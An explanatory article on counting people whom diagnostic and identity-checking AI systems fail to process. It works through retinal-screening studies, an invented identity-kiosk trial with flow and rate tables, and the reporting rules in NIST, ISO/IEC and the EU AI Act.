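Stored photographs can't fully show how often a test gives no result. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (2022) used pictures from Thai screening cameras with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels, but included only patients who had images of both eyes from both 2015 and 2017. This excluded anyone whom a clinic had failed to photograph in either year.

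### Keeping every patient in the table

Under the *intention-to-diagnose* method, researchers analyse everyone they meant to test. They add a third row for non-results to the usual 2 × 2 table, making it 3 × 2. In this invented example, software screens 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease.

| Software's result | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 160 | 76 |
| Ungradable | 20 | 40 |
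| Negative | 20 | 684 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

The conventional analysis deletes the middle row and finds a sensitivity of 160 in 180, or 88.9%. The intention-to-diagnose calculation treats each non-result as an error. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that an ungradable patient with the disease counts as a false negative, and one without it as a false positive. Sensitivity therefore falls to 160 in 200, or 80%. The generalised false reject rate in biometrics uses the same idea.

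| What happens to the 60 ungradable patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers leave them out | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Researchers count them all as errors | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| The clinic sends them home as if healthy | 80.0% | 90.5% |
| The clinic refers them all to a doctor | 90.0% | 85.5% |

No clinic could produce the second row, because it combines the sensitivity of a clinic that sends every ungradable patient home with the specificity of a clinic that refers them all. The intention-to-diagnose figures are therefore a deliberately pessimistic limit, like the worst case for faces missing from a benchmark. The 3 × 2 table does not depend on how a clinic handles ungradable patients, so readers can use it to calculate the row that fits their own clinic.

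In 2012, Georg Schütz and two colleagues measured the effect in studies of CT scans of the heart's arteries, work that formed his dissertation, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (Schütz, 2013). They found 120 eligible studies, but only 26 had enough detail to build both kinds of table. Those 26 covered 2,298 patients. Their pooled sensitivity was 98.2% in the ordinary table and 92.7% in the 3 × 2 table, so the share of diseased patients missed rose from about 2 in 100 to about 7 in 100. A positive scan multiplied the odds of disease by 9.1 in the ordinary table and by 4.4 in the 3 × 2 table.

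Sometimes the reference standard also gives no result, as happened for 40 people in the IDx-DR trial. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (2023) describes adding a third column to the table for such cases.

### Unclear answers and failed tests

A third row for inconclusive results can mix patients who have little in common. One scan may be sharp but show something that could be either a tumour or a scar, while another may be a blur. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, call the sharp scan a *valid* inconclusive result, because repeating the test should give the same answer, and the blurred scan *invalid*, because the test did not work properly. They would put only valid results in the 3 × 2 table and report invalid ones separately, with their causes.

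They also advise researchers to group valid inconclusive results according to what doctors would do next. In their example, a study of CT scans for bladder cancer, 111 results (about 15%) were unclear. Excluding those results, the scans had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 100%, and 99% of patients with a positive scan had cancer. But a patient with an unclear scan would still need an invasive examination, so for practical purposes the scan was positive. Counting unclear scans as positive raised sensitivity to 95% but lowered specificity to 83%, and only 58% of patients with a positive scan had cancer.

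The choice can affect sensitivity just as much. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* analyses breast samples taken with a needle, some of which the laboratory could only describe as suspicious. Sensitivity was 97.0% when the suspicious samples were left out, 97.4% when they were counted as favourably as possible, and 84.8% when they were counted as unfavourably as possible.

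A photograph of the retina that is too blurred to read is an invalid result. Researchers can reasonably leave invalid results out of the accuracy figures if the cause has nothing to do with the disease, as when skin bacteria contaminate a urine sample. The bladder study did this for five technical failures among 747 scans. But when a retinal photograph fails, the eye itself is often the cause. The study of reader variability cites a finding that half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease. In the IDx-DR trial, 30% of ungradable patients had the disease the software was meant to detect, against 24% of the others, though there were only 33 ungradable patients, so the gap could be chance. An ungradable result can therefore be a warning sign, and researchers can detect this only if they also apply the reference standard to people whose test failed.

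### What the reporting guidelines require

Item 15 of STARD 2015, the main reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, requires authors to explain how they handled indeterminate results from both the test and the reference standard. According to the EQUATOR Network's guide to the item, *Indeterminate results*, such results have made up as much as 40% of the total for some tests. The guide encourages authors to report how often they occurred and why, and to include failures to complete the test. It lists several acceptable ways to handle them, including ignoring them, but warns that this can bias the estimates. A study can therefore follow item 15 and still publish a sensitivity that leaves out every ungradable patient, as long as it reports the exclusion.

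Many studies did not do even that under the earlier edition, which had a similar item. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews published between 2005 and 2011 and found that 400 of 1,156 studies (35%) had reported inconclusive results adequately. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, perhaps partly because reviewers interpreted the item differently.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) sets minimum reporting criteria for studies of AI. One item on *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers the software's intended use and how it fits into an existing or new workflow. This item is the natural place to describe what happens to a patient who gets no result, but it does not mention such patients, so an author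 could describe the workflow only for people with gradable images.

### Where the patient goes next

A traveller whom a camera misses at a boarding gate goes to the desk for a slower version of the same check. A patient with an ungradable photograph may go to an eye specialist, who can examine the eye more thoroughly than the software would have. The referral can also help with a different problem. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* notes that dense cataracts often make photographs ungradable, and that these patients need an eye clinic for assessment and treatment anyway. So the harm from a non-result can depend on whether there is a good fallback, and with one the non-result can even be useful.

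A referral helps only people who can act on it. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. If only 10 of the 20 ungradable patients with the disease in the worked example keep their appointments, screening finds 170 of the 200 people with the disease, or 85%, instead of the 90% the table gives for universal referral. The doctor may also miss the disease in some who attend. In three studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases on the same reference scale.

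*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes Google's test of its own retinopathy software in 11 Thai clinics, where the team observed and interviewed nurses. The software was more than 90% accurate but rejected over a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and sometimes lost time retaking or editing pictures.

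Referrals on that scale would also have overwhelmed the specialists. Thailand had 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, and aimed to screen 60% of those people each year. The software rejected a fifth of images. If it had also rejected a fifth of patients, meeting the goal would have required 540,000 extra appointments a year, or 2,700 for each specialist. Some patients with serious disease would have waited longer.

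During the study, Google's researchers changed what happened when the software could not grade an image. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that eye specialists began to review these images alongside the patient's medical records, and patients were no longer referred automatically. This spared some patients a journey, a day's lost work and needless worry. The change could help even if the software rejected just as many images, because a specialist can sometimes read an image that fails the quality check.

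*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a larger Thai study that ran from December 2018 to March 2020. Of the 7,651 patients analysed, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, ungradable images or poor eyesight. That total measures the load on eye clinics, but it combines people whom the software found to be ill with people whose eyes it could not read. It also leaves out people whom the clinics could not photograph at all, because they were not eligible for the study.

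## How should an AI evaluation report the people it could not process?

An evaluation can avoid mixed totals like the one in the larger Thai study by following every person from arrival to outcome and recording the stage at which the system failed to process them. Biometric testers and medical researchers already use most parts of such a report, though rarely all of them together.

In this invented example, a benefits office tests an identity kiosk for two weeks. The kiosk reads the photograph on an applicant's identity document, finds the applicant's face, checks the quality of the picture it takes of the applicant, checks that a live person is present, and compares the two faces once. It allows three tries at the picture. During the trial, 1,000 genuine applicants each come to use the kiosk once, 800 of them under 65 and 200 aged 65 or over.

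### From arrival to outcome

| | Trace in the kiosk's log | Under 65 | 65 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who came to use the kiosk | | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Lost: never started | none | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Lost: document photograph unreadable | error message | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Lost: kiosk found no face | none | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| Lost: picture failed the quality check | error message | 14 | 10 | 24 |
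| Lost: failed the liveness check | error message | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| People whose faces the kiosk compared | | 752 | 160 | 912 |
| Lost: false non-match | match score | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| People the kiosk served correctly | | 744 | 159 | 903 |

The count starts with everyone who came, so it can't rely on the kiosk. Here, staff at the door and a separate video camera count arrivals. The kiosk's log covers only 960 people, because the kiosk records nothing when an applicant walks away or when it finds no face and returns to its start screen. In the kiosk test by Cook and colleagues, the testers' own equipment recorded every transaction and linked it to the volunteer's details, the pictures and the result of the quality check.

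Each loss has its own row because each has a different remedy. The IDx-DR trial published a similar count.

The log column shows which losses produced an explicit rejection and which were silent. A log can also contain a false entry. If the camera had photographed a bystander and the matcher had rejected that picture, the log would show a false non-match, and only the video would show that the kiosk never captured the applicant.

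Another 23 applicants declined to be filmed and are not among the 1,000. The report should mention them because the kiosk's end-to-end failure rate, 9.7% without them, would be 9.5% if it had served all 23 and 11.7% if it had failed them all. Cook and colleagues likewise disclose that they left out ten volunteers with missing demographic data and explain that the gaps had nothing to do with the kiosks.

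### Rates side by side

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional error rate: false non-matches among people compared | 1.1% (0.5–2.1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.5%) | 1.0% (0.5–1.9%) |
| End-to-end failure rate: people not served among all who came | 7.0% (5.4–9.0%) | 20.5% (15.5–26.6%) | 9.7% (8.0–11.7%) |
| Never succeeded on any of three days | 2.0–2.3% | 11–14% | 3.8–4.6% |

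The brackets in the top two rows are 95% Wilson intervals, which account for chance variation. The kiosk looks slightly better for older people on the conditional rate, but that result is based on a single error among 160 comparisons. End to end, the kiosk fails older people about three times as often as younger ones, a gap of 13.5 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 20 points.

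An engineer choosing a matcher needs the conditional rate, while an office manager deciding how many staff to put on the desk needs the end-to-end rate. Even the engineer should treat the conditional rate with care, because it leaves out people whose faces never reached the matcher. The matcher's error rate on all the older applicants could be anywhere from 0.5%, if it would have recognised everyone left out, to 20.5%, if it would have rejected them all.

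The bottom row separates persistent failure from bad luck. The kiosk failed for 97 people, and the testers invited all of them back on two other days. Of these, 51 succeeded at least once, 38 failed every time, and 8 did not return. The row gives a range because those 8 might all have succeeded or all have failed. The 38 included all 14 people with unreadable documents, who needed a different document rather than another visit. Inviting back only the people who failed means fewer people to retest, but it misses anyone who got through by luck on the first day and would usually fail.

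### Settings and the way out

The report has to give the settings because changing them moves people from one row to another. Suppose the kiosk's quality check rejects pictures that score below 40 out of 100. The testers kept the rejected pictures and rerun the trial on them with the limit lowered to 20. This time 15 of those pictures reach the matcher, which recognises 10 of them.

| Quality limit | Failed the quality check | Conditional error rate | End-to-end failure rate |
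|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 1.0% (9 of 912) | 9.7% |
| 20 | 9 | 1.5% (14 of 927) | 8.7% |

A report that gave only one setting and one rate would hide this trade-off from the buyer.

The report should also state the match threshold, the time limit, the number of tries and the software version. Every applicant in the trial was genuine, so the trial could not measure false matches. The report should include the false match rate from a separate test at the same settings, because a kiosk that let everybody in would have an end-to-end failure rate of zero in this trial.

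The last part of the report follows the 97 people after the kiosk failed them.

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff served them the same day | 48 | 31 | 79 |
| Staff served them on a later day | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Never got the service | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The kiosk takes two minutes. People whom staff served the same day waited a median of 35 minutes, and the others who got the service waited a median of six days. Counting the desk, the office served 99.3% of everyone who came, but that figure doesn't show that about one in five older applicants had to use the slow route. Google's test in Thailand is a good reason to publish the wait as well as the outcome. The desk will make mistakes too, so the office should also check a sample of its decisions.

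### The same rows for other systems

Other systems need different names for the stages, and a different unit.

| | Voice assistant | Retinal screening | Language model that accepts images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | request | patient | question about a picture |
| Independent starting count | separate microphone | appointment list | files the tester sent |
| Losses without a result | missed wake word, early cut-off, empty transcript | no photograph, ungradable photograph | file never arrived, refusal, unreadable answer |
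| Output that can hide a loss | invented text | diagnosis from a partial view of the retina | description of a picture the model never received |
| Fallback | button or keyboard | eye clinic | another person |

Testing a language model is easier than testing a kiosk because the tester sends every file and knows how many there were. It is harder to recognise when the model has answered without processing a file. Tests with the picture removed, like those of Asadi and colleagues, can reveal such answers.

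Developers of general-purpose models often publish a *model card* or *system card*, a document that describes a model's tests and known limits. The card is the natural place for this table and the rule for scoring missing answers, next to the accuracy scores.

### What US and international rules require

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's requirements for services that check who an applicant is. The requirements were written for US federal agencies and their suppliers, but other organisations can adopt them. A service that compares a face with a document must have a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of at most 1 in 100. No demographic group may do more than 25% worse than the population as a whole. The groups must include sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance, and the service must use the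 same threshold for everyone.

The invented kiosk's measured false non-match rates are within the limits. Its overall rate is 0.99%, so the limits allow a group up to 1.23%, and the rate for younger applicants is 1.06%. With only nine errors, the trial is too small to prove compliance, but the vendor could still claim it from these rates. The rates exclude the 88 people whom the kiosk never compared, and the section on biometrics sets no limit on failures to acquire. Loosening the quality check to 20 would serve ten more people but raise the false non-match rate to 1.5%, which is over the limit, so a vendor who wanted to comply would have a reason to keep the stricter setting.

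The limits for checking documents have the same gap. Temoshok and colleagues allow software to reject up to 10% of genuine documents, but they calculate that rate using only the documents the software processed, so it would leave out the 14 applicants whose documents the kiosk could not read. For liveness checks, they require a service to accept fewer than 7% of impersonation attempts but set no limit on how many genuine users it may turn away.

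Other parts of the guidelines come closer to requiring a full count. Services must test their technology in conditions much like those of real use, with the kinds of people and devices they expect. Their tests must conform to both ISO/IEC standards on biometric testing, and under the 2021 standard a report on matching must give the failure-to-acquire rate or state that it is unknown. But the service may publish only a summary, as long as it shows performance against the metrics the guidelines define. The summary could therefore omit failures to acquire even if the full report included them.

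The rules on exceptions are stronger. A service must document how it handles errors, and it should offer *trusted referees*, trained staff who can approve people unable to complete the usual process. Whenever a referee takes part, the service must record why (for instance, because an automated step failed), what evidence the applicant showed and what the referee decided. A service that follows these rules already has much of the data needed for the fallback table and would only have to add it up. The section on referees includes no requirement or recommendation to publish totals.

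Companies are still moving to the new version of NIST SP 800-63. Biometric Update's *ATARC publishes implementation guide for NIST SP 800-63-4* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has recently published criteria for that version.

The 2021 ISO/IEC standard has separate reporting clauses for enrolment, acquisition, comparison and whole systems. To conform, a test must follow all the clauses on planning, data collection, analysis, record keeping and reporting. The standard does not cover reliability or availability, so its rates would not include applicants who arrived when the kiosk was out of order. The 2024 ISO/IEC standard has a clause on reporting how testers handled exceptions, but it applies only to recognition, so it does not cover a camera that estimates customers' ages and fails to find some of their faces.

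### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act's accuracy and documentation duties cover systems it classes as *high-risk*, and they do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties because technical standards and national supervision were running late.

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
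| AI in products under existing EU safety law (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on the market by then | only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A benefits office that bought a high-risk system in 2026 could therefore use it unchanged until August 2030. The hypothetical kiosk would be exempt from the duties unless another part of Annex III applied. It only confirms a claimed identity, while the regulation's codes for high-risk biometric systems cover remote identification, sorting people into categories and recognising emotions.

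Where the duties do apply, they concern accuracy. The European Commission's *Article 15*, which reproduces that part of the Act, requires a provider to declare a system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The provider must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which can include backup plans. The Commission's *Article 13* adds that the instructions for use must describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups. Neither article mentions people who get no result, so a provider could declare the kiosk 99% accurate and give the false non-match rate as its metric.

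The technical documentation offers a better chance to ask about people the system could not process. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires it to include test logs, signed test reports, the accuracy for specific groups, and an explanation of why the chosen metrics are appropriate. An inspector could ask why a metric that leaves out a fifth of older applicants is appropriate for a benefits office. But the documentation goes to authorities, not the public. National bodies that enforce equality law will be able to request it when they need it for their work, which might help in a dispute like Robin Pocornie's.

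The Commission could close much of the gap without a new law. The Act requires it to encourage better ways of measuring accuracy and to write guidelines on the articles that contain these duties. The 2026 regulation requires it to design a simplified documentation form for smaller companies. A line on that form for reporting people who got no result would reach many providers.

### Objections to the scheme

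Listing refusals and wrong answers separately lets readers decide how bad each one is. If the only target is an end-to-end failure rate that counts every non-result as a failure, developers might make their software guess when it should refuse, such as when a photograph of a retina is too blurred for a diagnosis. Suppose new screening software refuses 60 more patients than the old version, all of whom are referred, and wrongly clears 10 fewer. A clinic that considers a false all-clear ten times as harmful as a referral should prefer the new version, because avoiding 10 false all-clears outweighs 60 extra referrals. If a false all-clear is only five times as harmful, the old version is better. The clinic could not make this comparison from one combined error rate.

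Testers can also check whether refusals were sensible. When the kiosk's testers lowered the quality limit, the matcher recognised 10 of the 15 additional people, so most of those refusals had been unnecessary. Testers can also add inputs that contain nobody, such as an empty room, and count a refusal as the right answer. These inputs belong in a separate score because the end-to-end rate covers only people who should have been served.

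Some applicants look away, ignore the instructions or leave after four seconds, so a developer may object that the rates depend on how people behave. But the instructions, screen and floor markings are part of the product. Cook and colleagues describe tests of face recognition as socio-technical because the people and signs matter as well as the software. A person's behaviour is also hard to separate from their body. According to the 2021 ISO/IEC standard, testers often cannot tell whether someone's features have changed or the person has presented them differently. For example, an older applicant with a stiff neck may seem uncooperative.

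A rate from one office may not hold in another, so the kiosk's report should describe the light, the signs and the help that staff gave. Buyers comparing two kiosks should insist on the same applicants and conditions for both, with half the applicants starting on each kiosk.

Another complaint is that a single end-to-end figure hides the cause. A rival kiosk could also fail 97 people, all because its scanner misread one type of driving licence, and the headline rates would be identical. New scanning software might fix the rival's problem within weeks, while the first kiosk needs changes at several stages. The flow table shows this difference, but people often quote headline rates without the table. The summary could therefore report in one sentence that the kiosk served 90.3% of the people who came and wrongly rejected 1.0% of those whose faces it compared.

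Silent misses take the most work to count, because finding them requires staff or video. Comparing two imperfect records gives an estimate of how many people both overlooked. Suppose staff noted 34 applicants missing from the kiosk's log, the video showed 34, and 28 appeared in both, for a total of 40 people. If the two records are independent, the video should have caught the same share of everyone missing from the log as it did of the people staff noted, which is 28 in 34. The estimated total is then 34 × 34 / 28, or about 41, so both records probably overlooked one person. People whom staff overlook in a crowd may also be hard to see on video, in which case the true number is higher.

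An operator could observe the system for two weeks each year, and after every software update, and apply the rate at which it misses people to the rest of the logs. A provider cannot film people using a phone app at home, but it can count those who opened the camera step and did not finish. It should state that it does not know how many of them the app failed to detect.

Breaking the results down by group requires personal data, and an office may worry about asking applicants for it. Since July 2026, a new article of EU law has let providers and users of any AI system process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct harmful bias and other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it when they have finished. The article does not require anyone outside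 the high-risk rules to run these checks, and its ban on sharing makes it difficult for outside researchers to verify the results.

Age bands are less sensitive than ethnicity, and they would have been enough to reveal the kiosk's largest gap. For small groups, the office can publish "fewer than five" instead of an exact number. Participation in the trial has to be voluntary, as Temoshok and colleagues require for tests with real users, so the people who decline need a separate row.

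The easiest way to manipulate the scheme is to change who counts as having tried. Every rate in this table comes from the same trial.

| Count starts with | People | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who came | 1,000 | 97 | 9.7% |
| People who started | 986 | 83 | 8.4% |
| People whose document the kiosk read | 972 | 69 | 7.1% |
| People whose face it found | 946 | 43 | 4.5% |
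| People whose picture passed the quality check | 922 | 19 | 2.1% |
| People whose faces it compared | 912 | 9 | 1.0% |

A vendor can defend almost any of these starting points, because someone who never touched the screen may have changed their mind and a torn document is not a camera failure. The tester should therefore choose the starting point before the trial and have somebody other than the vendor apply it. The 2021 ISO/IEC standard sets a useful precedent by defining a test subject as someone whose biometric data the tester *intends* to enrol or compare, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Some of the 14 people who never started may have gone to the desk because staff sent them there. If staff do this to people because they look old, it is *differential treatment* under the 2024 standard, and the report should count those cases separately.

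Even the widest starting point leaves out people who have heard that the kiosk does not work for them and stay at home. The office can look for them by comparing arrivals with its list of claimants. If 30% of claimants are 65 or over but only 20% of arrivals are, older people are underrepresented. They may prefer the telephone, so the office would have to ring some of them and ask why they did not come.
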